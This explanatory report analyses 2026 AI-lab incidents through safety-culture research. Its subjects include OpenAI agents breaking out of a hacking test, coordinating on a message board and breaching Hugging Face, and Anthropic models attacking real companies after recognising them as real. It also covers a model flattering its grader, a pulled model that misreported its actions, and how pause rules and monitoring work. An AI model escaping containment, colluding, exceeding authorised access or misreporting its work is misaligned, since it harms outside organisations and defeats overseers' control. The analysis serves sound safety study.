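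The agents' traffic overloaded the software service, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found unauthorised accounts and realised that the agents had taken control of the service. They shut it down, cancelled the agents' credentials and began closing the gaps. This response was much stronger than the one in June. However, on-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, and the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or realise that communication between agents mattered. This is probably an example of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. An organisation with sensitivity to operations would have noticed the unusual traffic before it brought the service down.

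OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, after staff had repaired the flaws they knew about and reported one to the software's developer. But staff had treated the incident mainly as a fault in the software, and the agents still had the same reasons to look for another way out. They reached the internet again just after midnight GMT on 8 July. A team reluctant to simplify would have waited to restart until somebody could explain why the agents had spent more than a week attacking the service.

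Agents launched by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to METR, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their new message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Nobody at OpenAI noticed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most did not take part. If there were 40,000, then 3% used the board, and a random sample of 100 agents' transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one from an agent that used it. However, the transcripts were extremely long, and even the outside investigators relied on AI to read most of them.

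Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had taken any OpenAI data. Apparently nobody involved considered that OpenAI's own agents might be responsible, although they had broken out of a test two weeks earlier. On 19 July, agents' activity inside OpenAI's own infrastructure set off another alert. The following day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about a week had passed since the break-in.

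Once OpenAI understood what had happened, responders took only hours to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether that day. But OpenAI did not report until 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, and on 29 July it found another copy still running. The HRO principle of commitment to resilience, which concerns recovering from errors, includes knowing in advance how to switch everything off.

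### How clear were the warnings?

Everyone judging these decisions now knows the outcome, which may make the alert of 27 June look more alarming than it did at the time. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events with several possible outcomes. Telling people which outcome had occurred made them think it had been more likely, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

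OpenAI says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The Next Web went further, claiming in its headline that earlier signals could have prevented the breach. But an earlier response might have failed, as the repairs of early July did. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and the company designed the system after it knew what to look for.

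Most security alerts are false or trivial, so a team can't stop work for all of them. Suppose stopping a test costs $50,000 and a break-in costs $10 million. Stopping is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing a break-in. If one in 1,000 alerts precedes a break-in, the chance for each alert is 0.1%, and stopping every time would be a waste. But if investigators confirm misconduct by agents in only 20 of those 1,000 cases, including the one that precedes a break-in, the chance for each confirmed case is 5%, ten times the threshold.

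By 27 June, OpenAI's staff had investigated the activity and knew it was real. The large number of false alarms is therefore a good excuse for ignoring a raw alert, but a weaker one for letting the test continue after that investigation. The figures in the example are invented, and OpenAI has not published how many similar cases its staff had seen without harm. The company could check for hindsight bias by mixing the June records with records of harmless alerts and asking engineers from elsewhere, who do not know the outcomes, which tests they would stop.

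Some warning signs became visible only when somebody assembled the data, as with the shuttle's seals and temperature. After the intrusion, OpenAI searched old training records and found that agents had tried to probe systems outside their tasks more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model. It also found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had not been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The test's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible.

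OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between the agents. All three had already appeared together in May, although the combination may still have been rare.

A lab can act on a weak warning sign, as Anthropic says it did in February 2026. Its staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to please a grader, so they discarded three days of training and changed the environments. The lost training was minor compared with the harm of a break-in, though the staff could not know whether they had prevented anything.

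### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's own incidents began with an open internet connection in its hacking exercises. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, knew about the connection. The models had to find a hidden piece of text called a flag, and their instructions did not say where they were allowed to look.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model recognised at some point that the target was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials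 from that system to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its old tests. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations that day and had identified these three incidents by 24 July. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in a letter that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the three incidents. The fourth incident, from January, strengthens that criticism because it lasted longer and the first review missed it too.

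In July, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular for the open connection. A month later, it wrote that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic had started a company-wide security drive in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The drive covered computing clusters and staff accounts but missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

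The misunderstanding is only part of the explanation. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Closing the connection would have protected the companies in Anthropic's exercises, but the models would still have been disposed to do harm.

### Accepted risks and missing owners

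Normalisation of deviance requires people to notice a departure from their own standard, judge it acceptable, and then treat the lack of harm as a reason to accept the next one. Nobody knew about Anthropic's open connection, so it does not meet the first condition. It was a latent condition in Reason's terms, and it survived through a lack of ownership, because each company could assume that the other had checked the network. Normalisation better describes what happened in Anthropic's training environments, where reviewers saw correct warnings and dismissed them as false alarms.

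OpenAI's case is more mixed. Its standard was to isolate agents from the internet and from each other. Staff saw agents break that standard in May and again in June, and in June they explicitly allowed the work to continue. Agents had also been misbehaving for weeks without any visible harm. This resembles the accepted damage to the shuttle's seals, but there is no public evidence that the June responders knew about the May incident, let alone found it reassuring. On 5 July, when the breach became impossible to ignore, OpenAI shut the service down, which people don't usually do in response to something they have come to regard as normal.

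Lack of ownership explains more of the sequence. One team saw the escape in May, on-call staff found the message board in June, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board. OpenAI says this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it has since promised to clarify who can decide to pause such work. It had also monitored models' reasoning mainly in agents that staff used for coding, rather than in research like this. Rasmussen's model also fits, because each group could leave a gap in the defences without seeing the gaps the others left.

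Some evidence also supports the simpler explanation that Vaughan rejected in NASA's case. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* describes emails in which two employees told executives, months before the intrusion, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said the company added no new protections. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company took such concerns seriously. The newspaper, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, saw the messages, but its account of what followed relies on anonymous staff.

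If that account is right, some executives knew about the weak monitoring and chose speed. They would have deliberately accepted a general risk, though not a risk from these particular agents, and people lower down could still have been confused. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A named owner might have connected OpenAI's three discoveries, but NASA's seals already had owners, who reviewed the damage before every flight and signed the forms. NASA needed someone to compare the seals with the original design requirement instead of with the previous flight. Neither remedy would be enough if executives had already decided that the tests could not wait.

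## How reporting and dissent work, and what silences them

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring did what companies usually ask of their staff, and by their account nothing changed. A concern leads to a better decision only if somebody notices a problem, tells someone who can fix it, convinces them it matters, and gets a response. People also need to hear what happened, or they may not speak up next time.

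Suppose each of four steps (noticing a problem, speaking up, being heard and getting action) works 80% of the time. The organisation then fixes about 41% of its problems this way. If fear halves the share of people who speak up, it fixes about 20%, even though staff are just as observant and managers just as willing to listen.

### Where concerns get lost

People may miss a hazard because it is out of sight, like Anthropic's open connection, or because they have grown used to it, like the damage to the shuttle's seals. Those who notice may keep quiet. While Columbia was in orbit, NASA engineer Rodney Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal to seek pictures of the wing "bordering on irresponsible". He never sent it, and later told investigators he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command.

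Rocha's silence was not unusual. Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 34 recalled not raising an important issue with a boss. Many feared that others would see them as troublemakers, and some thought speaking up would make no difference. The sample was too small to show how often people keep quiet. But the two reasons need different remedies, because protecting people from punishment doesn't help those who expect their boss to ignore them.

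Managers may also hear a warning and discount it. Independent security researchers told The New York Times that they had found flaws exposing OpenAI employees' internal messages, and that the company at first disregarded their reports. OpenAI's spokesman said it had acted immediately on flaws that outsiders raised. Some warnings never leave the company. Members of Congress complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to their earlier questions had left out the two employees' emails (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

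Sometimes people believe a warning but do too little about it. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, reports that an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, and that the agents began finding Hugging Face credentials around the same time. OpenAI thinks these discoveries were unrelated to the July break-in, but anyone who had investigated the agents' escape thoroughly might have noticed them.

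### Psychological safety at a furniture maker

After her 1996 study of drug errors, Amy Edmondson tested directly whether people learn more in teams where they feel safe to speak. In a study published in 1999, she surveyed 51 teams at an American office furniture company. Members rated seven statements about their team, such as whether it would hold a mistake against them and whether they could easily ask each other for help. Edmondson also asked how often the team sought feedback, discussed errors and tried new methods. People outside each team who depended on its work rated its performance.

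Teams with more psychological safety did more of this learning, and teams that learned more got better performance ratings. A team's confidence in its own ability did not explain its learning once Edmondson had accounted for psychological safety. This matters for frontier labs, where very able people may be confident in their technical skills but still hesitate to admit that they caused a problem.

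Edmondson surveyed one company at one time, so success may have made some teams feel safer, rather than safety making them succeed. She also measured learning and performance, not accidents. In 2017, Lance Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people, and again found that psychological safety went with more learning and information sharing. Chance is unlikely to explain a pattern this consistent across so many workplaces. But many of the studies asked the same people how safe they felt and how they behaved, and someone who likes her team may rate both highly.

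### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The US regulator, the FAA, set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA asked NASA, which does not license or punish pilots, to run the programme. The FAA still pays for the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

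The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form. NASA's analysts can phone the reporter for more information before they remove all identifying details and return the strip, stamped with the date. They warn the FAA or an airport about urgent hazards, add reports to a public database and publish lessons in a monthly newsletter. Pilots can therefore see that people read and use such reports.

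A pilot also has a selfish reason to report. If the FAA later finds that she broke a rule, it will usually record the violation but not fine her or suspend her licence, provided she reported it within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found another against her in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes are not protected, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with names attached.

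This immunity is most useful to a pilot who thinks somebody saw her mistake, so the database probably overrepresents errors that a controller could see on radar, compared with errors that nobody else knew about. NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often something happens. The reports are much more useful for finding a confusing chart than for measuring whether flying has become safer.

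Denmark went further in 2001 with a law that required aviation workers to report certain incidents but protected them from punishment. Its air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the law and more than 900 in the year after. The number of incidents is very unlikely to have risen 60-fold in that time, so most had gone unreported before the law.

AI has no equivalent of NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that the existing databases of AI incidents are voluntary and usually lack sensitive evidence, such as an agent's chain of thought. They want developers to keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request. A neutral body that collected reports from AI labs would also find it harder to protect its sources than NASA does. Removing a pilot's name hides her among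 hundreds of thousands of others, but perhaps five people at one lab know about a particular faulty grader, so it would be easier to guess who reported it.

### Drawing the line in a just culture

Under a just culture, an organisation protects people who make honest mistakes and people who report them, but not people who act recklessly, such as a pilot who flies drunk and reports it the next morning. David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, proposed consoling people who make a simple error, coaching those who drift into a risky habit without seeing the danger, and punishing those who knowingly take an unjustifiable risk.

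James Reason recommended a substitution test: asking whether another person with the same training might well have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual will not remove the hazard. The test is harder to apply when a whole department has got used to a shortcut, because each person who takes it looks less at fault as more colleagues do the same.

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, meant to give a patient a sedative. She could not find it in an electronic medicine cabinet, so she overrode the cabinet's restrictions and mistakenly took out a drug that paralyses the muscles. The patient died. Vaught admitted her mistake at once. She said nurses at the hospital used overrides routinely. Prosecutors stressed that she had missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap. A jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022,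 and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

Many nurses said the case would make them less willing to report errors. If the patient had survived, the override alone would probably not have led to a prosecution, so people judging such cases tend to draw the line between error and recklessness according to the harm done. Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who studies accidents, thinks who draws the line matters more than where it is. A manager who tolerated a shortcut for months has an interest in deciding that the employee who took it was reckless.

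### Bonuses for reporting nothing

Some employers pay bonuses to teams that go a certain time without an injury. Suppose each member of a 20-person crew gets $500 for every quarter in which nobody reports one. A worker who reports a sprained wrist then costs the crew $10,000, and her colleagues will know that they lost the bonus because of her report.

If each worker in a crew of 20 has a 2% chance of an injury per quarter, the crew should have an injury-free quarter about 67% of the time. If a bonus for injury-free quarters leads workers to hide half their injuries, the crew will report no injuries in about 82% of quarters, and managers will think the bonus has made work safer. Small injuries are also the easiest to hide, and they are often the best warning of a larger one.

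There is little direct evidence on how these bonuses affect reporting. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office found only two studies of the question, and neither detected an effect, though safety experts told the office they believed there was one. There is better evidence that under-reporting is common and depends on how a company treats safety. Tahira Probst and colleagues compared the injuries that 38 construction companies reported to the US government with insurance records from the same site. Companies with a poor safety climate had left out 81% of the injuries they should have reported, compared with 47% for those with a good climate.

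An AI lab that paid managers for having few security incidents would have the same problem. Paying for each report might instead produce many trivial ones.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that the clause embarrassed him. The company dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

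A threat can silence people even if a company never carries it out. OpenAI's terms also barred former employees from saying they had signed, so outsiders could mistake their silence for satisfaction. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking labs to stop using such agreements and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI staff had no confidential way to give evidence to the investigation into Altman's brief removal as chief executive in 2023.

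### What whistleblower laws cover

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report breaches of the law. The letter's signatories objected that many of the risks they worried about broke no law. California and the European Union have since extended their whistleblower protections.

| | California's frontier AI law | EU whistleblower rules applied to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | Since 2 August 2026 |
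| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI law | A breach of the AI Act |
| To whom | The attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power over them or power to investigate | The company, the authorities and, under certain conditions, the public |
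| Feedback | Large developers must run an anonymous channel and give monthly updates | Usually within three months |

California's AI law protects safety staff only when they report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law itself. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An engineer outside the safety teams who finds a hazard has to rely on the state's older, general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. The AI law also does not protect people who take their concerns to a journalist or to an outside group such as METR.

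The EU's rules protect more people, but still only those who report a suspected breach of the law. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which is when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations. European rules may also be of little practical use to an engineer employed in San Francisco.

Both laws make it easier to prove retaliation. In California, an employee who shows that her report contributed to her dismissal wins unless the company has clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Companies and employees often disagree about the reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of opposing a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies.

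A US federal bill would protect employees and contractors, including those who report a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public. It was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Wang had called publicly for slower AI development.

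A month earlier, the news site The Information had published a story about a technique that reportedly made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. The researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking anything to The Information.

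According to Korbak's post in The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. In Financial Express, Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove the access it had given her for recruiting, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

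Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired him, Korbak and Wang for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (Associated Press, 2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three wrote that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure which contacts with outsiders the company allowed.

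OpenAI says that the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter. It says it does not fire anyone for raising concerns and forgives good-faith mistakes. According to the Hindustan Times report, a spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

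Some facts favour OpenAI's account. It chose Korbak to work with METR even though he had complained internally that METR would get too little access. The researchers' letter also mentions a petition for slower AI development with 394 signatures from OpenAI employees, so public dissent was evidently common there. However, signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is safer than pressing the company to open its systems to outsiders. OpenAI gave no written explanation, and all three worked on outside oversight or readable reasoning. This makes the researchers' suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it. Both sides could be partly right if the three broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone less troublesome.

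OpenAI has not published its investigation, the policies in force at the time or the information it believes the researchers mishandled. It has also not said how it treated other staff who used Signal for work. Reason's substitution test would depend on this last point. If most people working with METR used disappearing messages, the three were following a local habit. They look more culpable if everyone else kept to approved channels. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, but they can also destroy the evidence needed to settle a dispute like this one. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them.

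### Fear and the need for secrets

Employees at OpenAI must decide whether to raise concerns before they know why the company fired their colleagues. An engineer might, for example, have $2 million in future shares that she would lose if her lab dismissed her. If she thinks raising a concern with METR carries a one-in-1,000 chance of dismissal, her expected cost is $2,000. If news of the firings raises her estimate to one in 50, her expected cost is $40,000. Her estimate would rise just as much if the firings were fair, as long as she believed the lab had punished people for talking to outsiders.

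A single well-known dismissal can silence many people. If five engineers notice a fault and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 83%. If fear cuts each engineer's chance to 10%, the chance of any report falls to 41%.

It is hard to tell how much fear there is at OpenAI. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns, but he has an interest in the dispute. thezvi noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that current staff had not commented. They might be afraid, agree with the company, or not want to discuss colleagues in public.

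OpenAI also has real secrets to protect. A rival that learned how a new model works could copy it without paying for the research. If the technique made models more capable but harder to monitor, a leak could also spread the hazard that worried the three researchers. Other secrets include customers' data, weaknesses in OpenAI's security and methods that could help an attacker. Explaining a dismissal in detail may reveal some of these secrets and may damage the reputation of someone who disputes the charge.

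Staff are less likely to misjudge what they may share when a company tells them in advance. Anthropic has told employees to share information with METR's embedded staff except in listed categories, such as model architectures. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for similarly clear rules. A company could also let an independent lawyer compare a disputed dismissal with similar cases and publish only whether the company had applied its rules consistently.

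Clear rules may still not be enough if staff doubt that speaking up will lead to anything. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of the outside groups now assessing OpenAI's models, may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company from rumours and mistakes. But an employee who is the only witness to a problem depends on her employer to confirm it, although Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses.

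## Stopping rules, safety cases and outside assessors

An employee who reports a problem usually has to persuade a manager that it is worth a delay, often when a delay would be most disruptive. A lab can avoid some of that argument by deciding in advance what will stop the work, and by requiring whoever wants to continue to show that continuing is safe.

### Who has to prove what

Stop authority is the recognised power of a person or team to halt work on safety grounds. The power does little good if the person who holds it must first prove there is danger, as the booster engineers felt they had to on the evening before Challenger's launch. A rule set in advance can reverse the burden of proof. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader. If the two of them have not solved the problem by the time the car reaches a fixed point, the line stops without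 anyone having to argue for it.

OpenAI adopted a similar rule in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how it works. Automated monitors examine what a model does and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. For its Astra models, it also covers every other use of tools.

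The change matters most for alerts that staff cannot resolve quickly. Suppose a lab gets 100 serious alerts in a year. Within half an hour, staff can show that 70 are false and 5 are real, but can't decide about the other 25, of which 2 are real. They will miss both if they stop work only when they can prove danger, whereas stopping unless they can rule danger out catches both and interrupts harmless work 23 times. At $50,000 a pause, the 25 pauses cost $1.25 million, which is worthwhile if each real case would otherwise cost more than $625,000.

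It also matters whether one team can order a pause alone. Suppose each of the three teams has an 80% chance of recognising a real emergency, independently of the others. At least one will recognise it 99% of the time, but all three will recognise it only 51% of the time. Letting any team stop the work also causes more unnecessary pauses. If each team mistakes a harmless alert for an emergency 20% of the time, at least one will want to stop for about half of the harmless alerts.

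Staff who dislike pausing can still avoid the rule by calling an alert a false alarm. Even under the new rule, someone in a hurry could have dismissed OpenAI's alert of 27 June as expected behaviour in a hacking test. A lab therefore needs a strict definition of a false alarm, and someone from another team to recheck a sample of dismissed alerts. Thirty minutes is also a long time for software that can take hundreds of actions in an hour.

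OpenAI's arrangements failed an early test on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got round the company's internet restrictions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff unsure whether they should stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The monitoring had worked, but people who expect a machine to act may wait for it. A lab could find such a fault earlier by setting off the alarm during a harmless run and timing how long the run takes to stop.

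Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to what the monitored models need to run. After a few months without incidents, a manager short of chips may see monitoring as an obvious thing to cut, as Rasmussen's model would predict.

### The pauses of 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine had set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development. The framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025 requires safeguards during development for any model with "Critical" capabilities, which could open up unprecedented ways of causing severe harm. However, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The decision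 to stop therefore rests with people who have promised investors a product.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever other companies did. Anthropic then dropped that commitment for cases in which it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their influence and their ability to study the most capable models. The race model supports the first part of this argument. But every lab can use the same reasoning, and a company can nearly always find a rival close enough to justify carrying on. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic removed the promise for many of those cases.

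Both companies nevertheless stopped work several times that year. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Staff had to move many other projects to more secure systems before restarting them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

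These upgrades proved insufficient, as Kahn points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). After the agent's escape on 20 September, OpenAI permanently stopped that training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences again by attacking them. The company says the September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

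Public anger over the Hugging Face intrusion makes it hard to know whether OpenAI would have paused without that pressure. Its decision in late September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test, because that model had not broken into anything. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always tell users truthfully what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

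The decision shows that OpenAI's own tests could stop a release, but cancelling probably cost the company less than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI already had a new model to sell. A model that misleads its users is also a bad product, and Sam Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI planned to train later versions from the same base model, and outside testers have since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Cancelling would be harder if customers loved the model and only the safety team distrusted it.

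By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. Anthropic told TechCrunch that no security incident had prompted the delay. If so, this is some of the best evidence that a lab will wait without a scandal to force it. But thezvi had judged in September that Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic a clear lead at the high end, and a lead is the condition under which Anthropic's revised policy still allows for a pause. A delay by a lab that was behind would be stronger evidence.

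### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It applies earlier than a stopping rule, which takes effect once work has begun. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) re-examine how AI developers have adapted the idea of a safety case from safety-critical industries. Britain, for example, began requiring one for every offshore oil and gas installation after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

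A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this training run will not let the model harm anyone outside the company". It divides that claim into smaller ones, perhaps that the model cannot reach the internet and that monitors would catch it if it did. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out. The safety case also lists its assumptions and the conditions under which the argument holds, including which model will run and which tools it may use. Reviewers can then challenge any part of the argument, which is much harder to do with a general assurance that the team has been careful.

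Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) distinguished four kinds of argument a lab could make that an advanced AI system is safe: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, its safeguards would prevent one, it would not try to cause one, or credible AI advisers consider it safe. The argument from inability is the simplest to test, but a lab can no longer use it for hacking once its models have broken into real companies. The lab then has to rely on arguments about safeguards and the system's intentions, for which the evidence is weaker.

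Early work focused on whether a finished model was safe to release, although *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also suggested that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop. OpenAI took up that idea on 29 September 2026 by publishing guidelines for making a safety case for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts.

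- Alignment training should avoid rewarding bad behaviour. People and AI agents check the training data, graders penalise attempts to exploit the environment, and no automatic grader sees the model's chain of thought. Developers also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop if this passes a set threshold.
- For containment, developers repeatedly attack their own test environments using partly trained versions of the model. They include every service the model could touch, such as a stored copy of the internet.
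- Monitoring should catch nearly all misaligned actions as they happen, alert someone on call and automatically pause the run. Developers keep the agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

Several of these precautions address failures that had already happened at OpenAI or Anthropic, including graders that saw the chain of thought and agents that took over a shared software service. The guidelines do not cover the use of models inside the company or after release. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

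By then, one of OpenAI's safety cases had already failed. The case for the run of 20 September assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but because it was written down, staff could see which part of the argument was wrong and that other runs might depend on it too. A long argument is quite likely to contain a false assumption. If a case depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being true, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is false. Safeguards that back each other up make an argument less fragile, provided that they do not share a weakness.

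The people who write a safety case usually want it to show that the system is safe. Britain's Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, when leaking fuel probably caught fire on a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger and was full of errors. BAE had left over 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. Most of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. Haddon-Cave suggested calling such documents "risk cases" to remind the people writing them to look for risks.

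Nancy Leveson argues that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages them to collect evidence for that conclusion and overlook the rest. She would rather they look for ways it could be unsafe. A lab could do this by paying a second team to write the case against a training run and judging that team on the real flaws it finds. It could also plant a false assumption in a draft and see whether the reviewers notice.

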